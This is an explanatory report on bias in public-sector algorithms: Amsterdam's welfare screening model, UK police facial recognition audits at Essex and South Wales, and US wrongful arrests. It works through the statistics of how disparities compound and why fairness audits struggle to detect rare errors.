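De Zwart accepted that the city used every recommended safeguard, but thought it should never have used past behaviour to predict what individual citizens would do. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council responded to the point about human bias by saying that members had always considered the existing process discriminatory. They saw this as a reason to change how the city treats welfare recipients, not to automate the screening. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the money might have been better spent on staff to meet people in person.

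The argument for trying again would be stronger if Smart Check had found more errors than caseworkers did. A city might accept some remaining bias in return for far fewer needless investigations, but Amsterdam's pilot led to more needless investigations. Any new attempt would need better labels, which random checks could supply. Rotterdam already did some random checks but mixed the results with those from tips and targeted sweeps. If a city kept the results separate, they would show how often each group makes errors and provide a baseline for both its model and its caseworkers. But random checks would also mean investigating some people without any reason to suspect them, which Amsterdam was trying to avoid.

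Amsterdam has no plans to use AI to screen welfare applicants again, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. De Zwart suggests using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

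## How do disparities grow between a camera and an arrest?

In a typical wrongful arrest, police already hold an innocent person's photograph, a search returns it as a possible match, an operator accepts the match, and an officer acts on it. If one group does slightly worse at each step, the differences multiply, and its members can be several times as likely to be arrested by mistake. Human checks protect people in every group, but they narrow the gap only if they catch a larger share of the mistakes about the worse-off group. Researchers have reasonable evidence about some of these steps but very little about others, so nobody can say how large the combined effect is.

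### How small differences multiply

Suppose a city has two groups of 100,000 people, none of whom has committed a crime. All the rates in this table are invented.

| Step | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this step | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police hold the person's photograph | 10%, or 10,000 | 15%, or 15,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A search wrongly returns it | 1% of those, or 100 | 2% of those, or 300 | 2 | 3 |
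| An operator accepts the match | 20% of those, or 20 | 25% of those, or 75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Officers make an arrest without other evidence | 10% of those, or 2 | 12% of those, or 9 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

No single step more than doubles the risk for Group B, but its members are 4.5 times as likely to be wrongly arrested. The second step could combine two smaller differences. If more cameras cover Group B's streets, police might run 1.25 times as many searches for suspects who resemble its members, and the software might make 1.6 times as many mistakes in each search.

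The checks in this example prevent the arrest of 291 of the 300 wrongly matched people in Group B, even as the ratio between the groups rises from 3 to 4.5.

Differences can also cancel out. If operators knew that the software was worse with Group B and accepted only 8% of the group's false matches, about three of its members would be arrested instead of nine. Something similar could happen in real systems. In Amsterdam's welfare office, caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones, while the first version of the model did the reverse.

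### Whose photographs police hold

Britain's custody images are of people whom police detained, and Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that large numbers of them were never charged. An arrest that led to no conviction can therefore expose someone to every later search of the images. If police arrest one group more readily on weak grounds, more of its innocent members will be in the database.

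The database is national, so the risk extends beyond places where police search a lot. Alvi Choudhury, 26, says police arrested him in February for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

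Police forces differ in how often they run face searches of the national database. In 2023–24, London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 and Greater Manchester's force ran 5,290, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. London has about three times as many residents as Greater Manchester, so its police searched roughly twice as often per resident.

According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, the police inspectorate for England and Wales told forces in 2025 to require a search of the national database before closing an investigation. It also praised the forces that searched most. More searches should solve more crimes, but at a constant error rate they also produce more false matches.

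### Where the cameras are

Two disparities combined at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators also noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Staff confronted customers, threw some out and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

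If a chain puts cameras in twice as large a share of its stores in one community as elsewhere, and the software makes mistakes twice as often there, that community's shoppers face four times as many false alerts as other shoppers. If the software were equally accurate everywhere, they would still face twice as many. Rite Aid used poor photographs and trained its staff badly, so the algorithm was not the only cause of its false alerts.

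Police have a better reason than most shops to watch some places more than others. London's force sends its camera vans mostly to areas it classes as crime hotspots, where residents may want them. But police identify hotspots from recorded crime, which depends partly on where they patrolled before, and the vans still scan innocent shoppers there more often. A fair comparison would count camera hours per passer-by in areas with similar levels of crime, as measured by something that doesn't depend on police activity, such as a victim survey.

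### Whom officers choose to scan

When police use face recognition on a phone, the officer chooses whom to scan. South Wales Police used this officer-initiated face recognition on 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, including two children under ten. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures through a freedom of information request. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those scanned, compared with 7% of residents and 11% of people arrested in the area.

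The size of the disparity depends on the comparison:

compared with residents: (24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93) = 4.2

compared with arrests: (24 ÷ 11) ÷ (76 ÷ 89) = 2.6

An ethnic minority resident was therefore about four times as likely to be scanned as a white one. The gap is smaller when scans are compared with arrests, but still large. About 65 of the 271 people scanned were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 30 if their share of scans had matched their share of arrests. A difference that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few scans.

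Neither comparison is ideal. The population figures leave out visitors to Cardiff and Swansea and include many people officers never meet. Arrests are closer to the situations in which officers use the phone, but they also reflect officers' choices. If police already arrest ethnic minority people too readily, a comparison with arrests will understate the problem. The best comparison would be with everyone officers needed to identify but couldn't.

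The reasons for the scans also matter, because a disparity among suspects would be more worrying than one among missing people, whom police are trying to help. More than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. Others were of people who officers thought might harm themselves or others. About one in ten was of a suspected missing person, and officers used the software to identify a dead person about once a fortnight.

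When the software found a match, officers made an arrest in 48% of cases and took no further action in a third. A breakdown of those results by ethnicity would help show whether officers scan ethnic minority people on weaker grounds. They might be doing so if those scans led to no action much more often than scans of other people, although the comparison could mislead if officers scanned the two groups for different reasons.

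Bot Mutiny reports that the force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach. The force also said that the technology was at an early stage and that supervisors scrutinise each use. A more accurate algorithm would not reduce this disparity, because it arises before the software compares any faces.

### How heavier watching creates false alerts

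Extra surveillance can produce a large disparity even if nobody is prejudiced and the software works as designed. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models systems that check each person against a long list of attributes, such as places visited, payments and phone contacts, and flag anyone who matches enough of them.

Innocent people match some attributes by chance. Suppose a city has 10,000 map squares, and police are interested in anyone who visited one of five squares where crimes took place. If cameras record an innocent person in ten random squares, the chance that at least one is among those five is about 0.5%. If cameras record the person in 40 random squares, the chance is about 2%, even though the person has done nothing more suspicious.

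One of Pollanen's examples has two districts of 100,000 innocent people each. The system checks 100 attributes. The chance of matching any one of them is 0.5% in District A and 2% in District B, so residents average 0.5 chance matches in A and 2 in B. The share of innocent people whom the system flags is approximately:

false positive rate = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

λ is the average number of chance matches, and m is the threshold, here the number of matches needed for an alert. Pollanen works out the case of three matches, and the same formula gives the other rows.

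| Matches needed | False alerts in District A | False alerts in District B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,300 | 86,500 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 32,300 | 22 |
| 5 | 17 | 5,265 | 306 |

Someone in District B is four times as likely to match any one attribute, 64 times (4 × 4 × 4) as likely to match three particular attributes, and 1,024 times as likely to match five. The overall ratios are lower, but they also grow by a factor of about three to four for each extra match required. Raising the threshold from three to five still spares about 27,000 people in District B, so it is better for both districts even though it makes the ratio far worse.

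A single threshold can't remove the disparity, but separate thresholds could bring the districts' false alerts closer together. If the system required six matches in District B and three in District A, it would produce about 1,660 false alerts in B and 1,440 in A. Pollanen accepts that separate thresholds might equalise the rates but objects that they would build the unequal surveillance into the rules. Pollanen concludes that only equal data collection can remove the disparity. Separate thresholds still have a statistical justification, because a match is weaker evidence about someone who has been watched more. But police might struggle to defend a rule that depends on a suspect's address, and they would need to know how much more one district is watched than the other.

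The model assumes that everyone in a district has the same chance of a match, that each attribute either matches or doesn't, and that the threshold stays fixed. It also assumes that everyone is innocent, so it can't show how many offenders a system would catch or how many more it would miss at a higher threshold.

The least realistic assumption is that one match doesn't make another more likely. Someone who lives beside one crime scene probably walks past others. In the extreme case, where a person matches either all 100 attributes or none, the system would flag 500 people in District A and 2,000 in District B at any threshold, a ratio of 4. Real data would fall between that extreme and complete independence, so the figure of 306 is not a forecast. But correlation doesn't make the system safe, since at a threshold of five matches the extreme case would raise the number of false alerts in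 District A from 17 to 500.

Pollanen tried the idea on public datasets rather than on a working surveillance system, since operators rarely release data from these systems. In census data, with a threshold of eight matches, a subgroup that made up 2% of people produced 17% of the false alerts.

The model could describe a program that adds up many small signs of suspicion, but it is less suited to a live face recognition camera, which makes only one kind of comparison. Exposure has a simpler effect there. If two groups have the same error rate and one goes through twice as many scans, it gets twice as many false alerts.

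### Can human review remove the bias?

According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, an operator checks the results of a retrospective search before an investigating officer reviews any match. The effect of these checks on the disparity is:

ratio after review = ratio before review × (share of Group B's false matches accepted ÷ share of Group A's accepted)

In the invented example, the ratio was 3 before an operator saw any images. To remove the disparity, operators would have to accept false matches from Group B a third as often as those from Group A.

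There is little reason to expect human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, since people tend to struggle with the same images. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the software is often more accurate than people are. Even with good photographs, a new hairstyle can make it hard to tell whether two pictures show the same person. In the United States, police arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched him to a surveillance image so poor that a person would also struggle with it.

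The search makes the operator's job harder because the software returns the closest lookalikes from millions of photographs. An operator who does well on ordinary pairs of faces may do much worse on these lookalikes.

A second reviewer adds less protection than it might seem if both reviewers look at the same images. If each lets through 10% of false matches, 1% will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% will when the same lookalikes fool both. Checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime is much more useful because it doesn't depend on the face.

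The police inspectorate's November 2026 report on retrospective searches found that some investigators didn't always look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action", according to Bot Mutiny. Some users uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the lack of a comprehensive law made it harder for forces to understand when they could search and what safeguards they needed.

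Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for Britain's police chiefs, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police were committed to using it responsibly. Pete Fussey, who used to advise the police on face recognition, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny and that the report contains examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks.

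The inspectors' findings show that human review sometimes fails, but not how often. If 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match, operators had about 590 sets of results to review every day. If they and the investigators had wrongly accepted a match in one case in 1,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 216 innocent people would have come under suspicion that year. The real rate could be much higher or lower.

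Some evidence suggests that operators reject most of the possible matches they see. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reported a match rate of only about 2%. If that figure counts results after human review, and if the software returned possible matches in Scotland about as often as it did in the inspectorate's figures, operators must have discarded nearly all of them. But the figures come from different years and mostly different forces, and Scotland's poor images may have produced fewer possible matches.

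Review is probably more effective when the person is present. An officer who gets a live alert can compare the image with the person's face, ask for a name and check identification, while an investigator working from a CCTV image may not meet the suspect until the arrest. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police counted 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 as correct, but fewer than half of the alerts (962) led to an arrest. A false alert on the street still means an unwanted encounter with the police, but it can end in minutes.

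*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's data regulator also found weaker compliance in retrospective searches than in live use. Retrospective searches get less public attention than live scanning, but they may carry a greater risk of wrongful arrest.

People don't always defer to software. In the Colombian experiment on crime reports, many police captains overrode advice that would have made their estimates more accurate. Human review is still not a reliable correction for bias, since a reviewer can trust a false match and ignore a useful warning. A police force could test its operators by adding known lookalikes from different groups to their normal work, counting how many they accept, and using the results in the formula for the ratio after review.

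### Known wrongful arrests

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen in recent years.

In several of these cases, an ordinary check could have prevented the arrest. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Police had a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and no other good evidence against him. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never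 been. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

Jacksonville, Florida, has had several such cases. A North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over a crime there that he did not commit, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). Another man, from southwest Florida, is suing two police agencies after his wrongful arrest for trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the agencies are liable.

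In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames police for treating possible matches as probable cause (the legal ground American officers need for an arrest) instead of as leads to investigate. On McConvey's account, human review failed because officers skipped the independent investigation that should have followed the search.

These nine cases prove that wrongful arrests happen, but they can't be turned into an error rate because nobody has a national count of face recognition searches or of the arrests that followed. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it, but that figure covers one city, while the nine cases come from across the country. The count of wrongful arrests is also incomplete, since a case becomes known only if someone discovers the mistake, learns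 that police used face recognition and makes it public. Some defendants may never learn that a search led police to them.

For the same reason, the racial make-up of the known cases doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the software. Suppose 80% of police searches are for Black suspects and the software and officers are equally accurate for everyone. About 80% of the people wrongly arrested would probably still be Black, because most false matches are between people of the same race. The known cases are consistent with higher error rates for Black faces, more frequent searches for Black suspects, overrepresentation of Black people in the databases, or all three.

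### What remains on file

A wrongful arrest can leave a person more exposed to surveillance long after police admit the mistake. Police add every new custody photograph to the collection they search next time, and the inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. In the invented example, police could add or update photographs of nine innocent people in Group B and two in Group A after wrongly arresting them. Arrest records can also raise a person's risk score or become training data for another model.

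Records of the search may be missing. CaraComp lists incomplete logs among the inspectors' findings, and Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch warned that people could wrongly become suspects without knowing why. Without a log, a force can't tell whether its searches lead to more mistakes about one group, and a defendant may have no way to challenge the match.

A court order doesn't always clear the record either. In another Jacksonville case, police wrongly arrested a 38-year-old father whom reporters call Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and a court ordered him separated from his daughter, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case, but at least one police report survived. The deputy responsible is not on a list of unreliable officers, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t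 on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026).

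## What can a fairness audit establish?

A fairness audit can show that a system treated groups differently, if the difference is large or the errors are common. It can rarely prove that the system treats everyone equally, because the most harmful errors are often too rare to compare between groups. Essex Police had this problem in 2025, when two research teams tested its live face recognition software and reached different conclusions.

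### Four kinds of audit

In a laboratory test, researchers run software on images of people whose identities they know, so they can count both wrong matches and missed ones. They can also repeat the test at other thresholds or with a rival product. The results apply only to similar images and people, so Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that test data must reflect the population police will scan.

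In a staged field trial, volunteers walk past working cameras. The researchers know who walked by, so they can count how many of them the system missed in real crowds and weather. But volunteers cost money, and most trials have too few of them to measure rare errors.

Deployment records cover millions of faces but, like London's street figures, can't give a true positive rate. Police also don't know the ethnicity of everyone they scan, so they can't work out false positive rates by group.

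Governance audits examine how an organisation uses a system, including its legal basis, training and record-keeping. They can uncover problems that no test of the software would. For example, police inspectors found investigators treating possible matches as evidence.

Some audits combine several designs. For a 2019 report, University of Essex researchers observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials and analysed their legality. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that only eight of the system's 42 matches were correct.

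### Two tests of one system

Essex Police has scanned crowds since August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight, set to a threshold of 55 on a scale from 1 to 100. In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. The system found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups.

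In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the deployments, estimates that if 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the camera, it would find about ten more of the Black people. Being found more often would help a missing child but not someone wanted for arrest. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, said Black offenders' higher chance of being identified warranted further investigation.

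The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the same software on video from 2022. The video shows the 401 volunteers from the laboratory's other face recognition tests walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of them. It found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the laboratory did not consider the differences between groups statistically significant.

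The laboratory judged the software equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 63. Essex Police lists 65 instead of 63. The discrepancy makes little difference because the software produced no false alerts in the test at thresholds above 61.

### How both results can be right

A result is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups were really the same. The laboratory found 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of white ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is therefore:

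3.2 ± 1.96 × √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about −1 to 7 points

The data fit a true gap of zero, but they also fit a gap of seven points in favour of finding Black people.

The gap should also have been smaller in the laboratory's test, because the software found nearly everyone. Suppose the similarity scores for correct matches form a bell curve for each group, and the curve for Black people sits a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the curve for white people. In poor conditions, where the software finds only 45% of white people, it will find 55% of Black people, a gap of ten points. In better conditions, where it finds 88% of white people, it will find about 92% of Black people, a gap of four points. The same modest difference in scores could therefore produce both results.

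Conditions were probably better in the laboratory's videos. The weather was sunny, the watchlist photographs were taken the same day, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the share of people the system found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

The laboratory's own figures also contain stronger evidence of a gap than its conclusion suggests. It tested whether the six combinations of ethnicity and sex differed as a whole, which can hide one large difference among several small ones. Its standard errors allow a direct comparison of Black men with white men:

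(94.3 − 86.5) ÷ √(1.4² + 2.1²) = 3.1 standard errors

A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons. It is the largest gap among 15 comparisons between the six groups, and multiplying the probability by 15 to correct for selecting it afterwards gives about 3%, still below the usual 5% threshold. But more Black volunteers took part on the Piccadilly Circus day, when the software worked best for everyone, so some of the gap may come from the location.

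An independent committee that advises Essex's public services discussed the two studies in November 2025. It told the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

### What the force said about false alerts

Essex Police's public summary, *Live Facial Recognition*, states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". Jennings writes of the Cambridge results that "disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". But the Cambridge report, as Wilding and Booth quote it, says that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, which it calls "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

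Black participants made up 23.8% of the observations. If each false alert were equally likely to fall on any observation, the chance of four or more out of six falling on Black participants would be:

15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ = 0.032, or about 3%

This calculation assumes that every observation is independent. But the actors walked past repeatedly, and someone who looks like a person on the watchlist may set off an alert each time. The 3% figure is reasonable if the six alerts came from six different people, as Wilding and Booth's account suggests, but the evidence is weaker if one person set off several.

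The laboratory's results show how much it can matter whether an audit counts alerts or people. At a threshold of 55 there were seven false alerts, and the rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of them, while a Black man and an Asian man set off one each. Black people made up 28% of the volunteers, so if the alerts were independent, the chance of six or more of the seven falling on them would be about one in 400. But only three people set off the alerts, and the chance that at least two of three would be Black is about 19%. The laboratory avoided treating repeated alerts as independent by calculating a rate for each volunteer before averaging the rates.

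It also tested lower thresholds, where false alerts are more common and the groups are easier to compare. These figures are for a watchlist of 180,000 faces:

| Threshold | People found | False alerts | Volunteers who set them off | False positive rate, Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
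| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The disparity is statistically significant at 50 but not at 55. Black people probably still face more false alerts at 55, but seven alerts are too few to prove it. The force was right that false alerts are rare, but it should also have told the public that both studies contained signs, though not proof, that these alerts fall more often on Black people.

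### How many people would a test need?

National police guidance suggests that live systems should produce fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 for one group and 2 in 1,000 for another. The number of independent observations needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit for significance, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the answer is about 23,500 per group. The laboratory had roughly 1,100 walks by Black volunteers and 1,700 by white ones, and repeated walks by the same person count for less than the same number by different people.

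Measuring rarer errors requires even larger samples. The laboratory expects about one false alert per 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800, close to the size Essex uses. A trial would need about 1.3 million observations per group to detect a doubling of that rate, so each of Cambridge's 188 actors would have to walk past the cameras more than 14,000 times.

This is why the laboratory used such a long watchlist. A list 100 times as long should produce about 100 times as many false alerts, which makes groups easier to compare. The laboratory then scaled the rates down for shorter lists. The method is sensible, but its results depend on who is on the list. The laboratory's list had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, and a real watchlist probably would not.

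To show that a system is fair, an auditor could choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and test whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit for correct identifications were five percentage points, the laboratory's interval of −1 to 7 would fail. The software might still be fair by that standard, but the test would not have shown it.

The laboratory's use of "equitable" also depends on how much harm a disparity does. A statistically significant disparity can still count as equitable if its effect on people is negligible, for example because even the worst-off group has fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects about one false alert per 370 faces for Black women and calls this inequitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, it expects about one per 3,700 and calls the software equitable,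 although Black women would still have the highest rate by far.

### Two kinds of fairness, one threshold

The two studies also pointed to different thresholds. Cambridge suggested one below 55, according to the Essex Police website. A lower threshold should narrow the gap in correct identifications, because the system would find more people from every group. In the laboratory's test, the gap between Black and white men fell from about eight percentage points at 55 to five at 45. But the false positive rate for Black women rose from 0.8% to 5.0%, while the rate for white women stayed at zero.

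The force asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, to help interpret the results. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional reason. He also advised against setting it above 55, because police would miss more offenders. A threshold of 51 would find another 1.7% of the people sought, but Taylor thought this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

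That rise matches the laboratory's figures for a watchlist of 180,000. Essex's lists average about 2,000 people, so the rise would be about one-ninetieth as large, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces. The force scans about 34,000 faces per deployment and gets four or five correct alerts. By the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 51 would add nearly one false alert per deployment but only one correct alert every 11 deployments. The advice is still sound, though the case for it is weaker if false alerts are rarer in practice than the laboratory expects.

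False alerts do seem to be rarer in crowds than in the laboratory. Jennings reports four among 2,586,230 faces, while the laboratory's rate would imply about 50. The crowd may have been harder to scan than volunteers walking towards a camera, which would reduce both false alerts and correct ones. The Cambridge finding that the system missed half the people on the watchlist fits that explanation.

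The force's website gives different figures. It reports four false alerts among "more than 108,000 faces", while the equality assessment covers about 24 times as many faces. The website also gives a false alert rate of less than 0.2% as equivalent to fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the laboratory's longest watchlist and the ratio from its shortest.

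### What the tests left out

According to the website, all four false alerts resulted from poor-quality watchlist images, but according to the equality assessment, one image was of reasonable quality, and its match scored 55.19, just above the threshold. Another was a large image file showing a missing child from the side, and the software matched it to the wrong person with a score of 75.46. No false match in the laboratory had scored above 61, but the laboratory used front-facing photographs that met police standards. A threshold that prevents all false matches with good photographs may not prevent them with the photographs police have.

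Neither study can show whether Essex Police's watchlists are fair. The force does not routinely record their demographic make-up because, it says, it chooses people using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. But crime data can reflect unequal policing, so a list based on it could still be skewed. The laboratory warns that the make-up of a watchlist or custody database can also affect who gets false alerts. A mostly Black watchlist might explain some of the six false alerts in Cambridge's trial.

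The Cambridge researchers examined who appears on watchlists, but the force draws up a new list for every deployment, so one study can't describe them all. The force's procedure, updated in April 2026, requires extra safeguards before officers add children, disabled people or, in some cases, people who have changed gender (Essex Police, 2026). Recording ethnicity too would take little more work.

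Audits can also miss bias against small groups. The laboratory's volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, too few for separate results. False alerts were most common among Black women and among people in their twenties, so young Black women may have the highest rate, but the laboratory did not publish results that combined age, sex and ethnicity. Amsterdam similarly missed its welfare model's bias against parents.

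A software update can also make an audit out of date. After the Cambridge study, Corsight altered the algorithm and said it had reduced the gap in correct identifications. After the false alerts in August 2025, the force and the company changed the system to reject watchlist faces less than 100 pixels wide and to ignore passing faces below 60 pixels. The force still cites the two studies as evidence for its threshold, although neither tested the system with all these changes.

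The force resumed scanning in April 2026. Corsight has since announced that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 118,000. That is a good result for the public as a whole, but with no false alerts, there are none to compare between groups. The force's published records include one deployment with an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert, so officers may have approached the wrong person after the software found the right one.

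Auditors of crime and fraud models also face biased labels, which can make an unfair model pass and a fair one fail.

A test of accuracy cannot show whether police should use a system at all. Essex Police made 120 arrests in its first 76 facial recognition deployments, or one for every 21,600 faces scanned. Those arrested included people wanted for serious offences, but Big Brother Watch says the Cambridge research found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. People can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the scanning is worthwhile.

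### Comparing how often searches succeed

When auditors can't test a system directly, they sometimes look at what happens after police act. The outcome test, associated with the economist Gary Becker, compares how often searches of different groups find something. If searches of one group succeed less often, police may be searching its members on weaker evidence.

The test can find discrimination where there is none. Suppose officers search everyone who has at least a 20% chance of carrying a weapon, whichever group they belong to:

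| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% chance | 100 | 100 |
| People with a 60% chance | 100 | 20 |
| Searches | 200 | 120 |
| Weapons found | 80 | 32 |
| Share of searches that succeed | 40% | 27% |

Officers applied the same standard to both groups, but searches of Group B succeeded less often because fewer of its members were high-risk. An outcome test would wrongly suggest discrimination against Group B.

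It can also miss real discrimination. Suppose officers search anyone in Group B who has at least a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, and the group has 100 people with a 10% chance and 100 with a 70% chance. They would find 80 weapons in 200 searches, the same success rate as for Group A, even though they applied a harsher standard to Group B.

The relevant measure is how often searches succeed among people who only just meet the standard, which in this example is 20% for Group A and 10% for Group B. Officers rarely record how suspicious they were, so researchers have to estimate it with a statistical model. Software makes the comparison easier because it records a score. An auditor could compare the share of correct alerts in each group among live alerts that scored between 55 and 60, though Essex has had so few false alerts that this would require years of data.

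Essex now plans to review alerts, stops and arrests every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. Its earlier review found no disparity in what happened after an alert. This finding is useful evidence about how officers behave, but it can't confirm or refute the Cambridge result, which concerns people who never set off an alert.

### Who can audit, and what gets published

Both Essex studies depended on help from the police. The laboratory also used about 180,000 custody images from the Metropolitan Police, which outsiders could not normally obtain. A police force that commissions a study can usually influence what the study covers and when the public sees it. Essex listed the laboratory's testing under May 2025 and paused scanning that August, but both reports came out in March 2026. The public learned of the pause from a regulator's audit that same March.

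Before these studies, the force had relied on much weaker evidence. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that an earlier equality assessment used tests of entirely different algorithms. This became known only after Big Brother Watch obtained the document through a freedom of information request. The force had also repeated Corsight's claim that its algorithm was essentially the least biased available, but NIST held no information to support it.

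The February 2026 assessment still includes a version of that claim. It says that Corsight's false match rate in a 2022 test ranged from 0.05% for white women to 0.11% for Black women, and describes the difference of 0.06 percentage points as the lowest of any algorithm submitted. It does not mention that the higher rate is 2.2 times the lower one. The 2022 results also may not apply to the version Essex uses now.

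An organisation may also reject an audit it commissioned. The Metropolitan Police attacked the findings of the 2019 study and kept using live face recognition, though the University of Essex says the study shaped police processes and was central to a submission by England's surveillance camera commissioner to the Court of Appeal. Essex Police, by contrast, stopped scanning for about seven months and changed its system. The laboratory's tests of the national custody image database helped persuade the Home Office to replace the database's software.

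### What the law requires

British police have to check for bias largely because of *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, the case in which the commissioner made that submission. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the force scanning his face in public. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

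The court ruled that the force broke the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must give proper consideration to the need to eliminate discrimination, a rule known as the public sector equality duty. The software company had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court thought this might be understandable but ruled that it did not release the police from their own duty. Having an officer check each match before acting was not enough either. The court also found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

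The ruling led to better testing. The laboratory's 2022 volunteer trial followed it, and the Corsight test reused the trial's video. But the duty only requires a force to investigate and consider the risk of discrimination. A force can find a disparity, consider it seriously and still decide to keep scanning. Big Brother Watch argued that Essex had probably breached the duty by relying on its earlier assessment, which is a stronger complaint than that a disparity exists.

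The ICO, the data regulator, tells all police forces in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) to test routinely for bias from the technology, the training data or the watchlist. Its audit gave Essex a "reasonable" rating for live scanning and a "high" one for retrospective searches. Those ratings concern compliance with data protection law, so they are not evidence that the algorithm treats groups equally.

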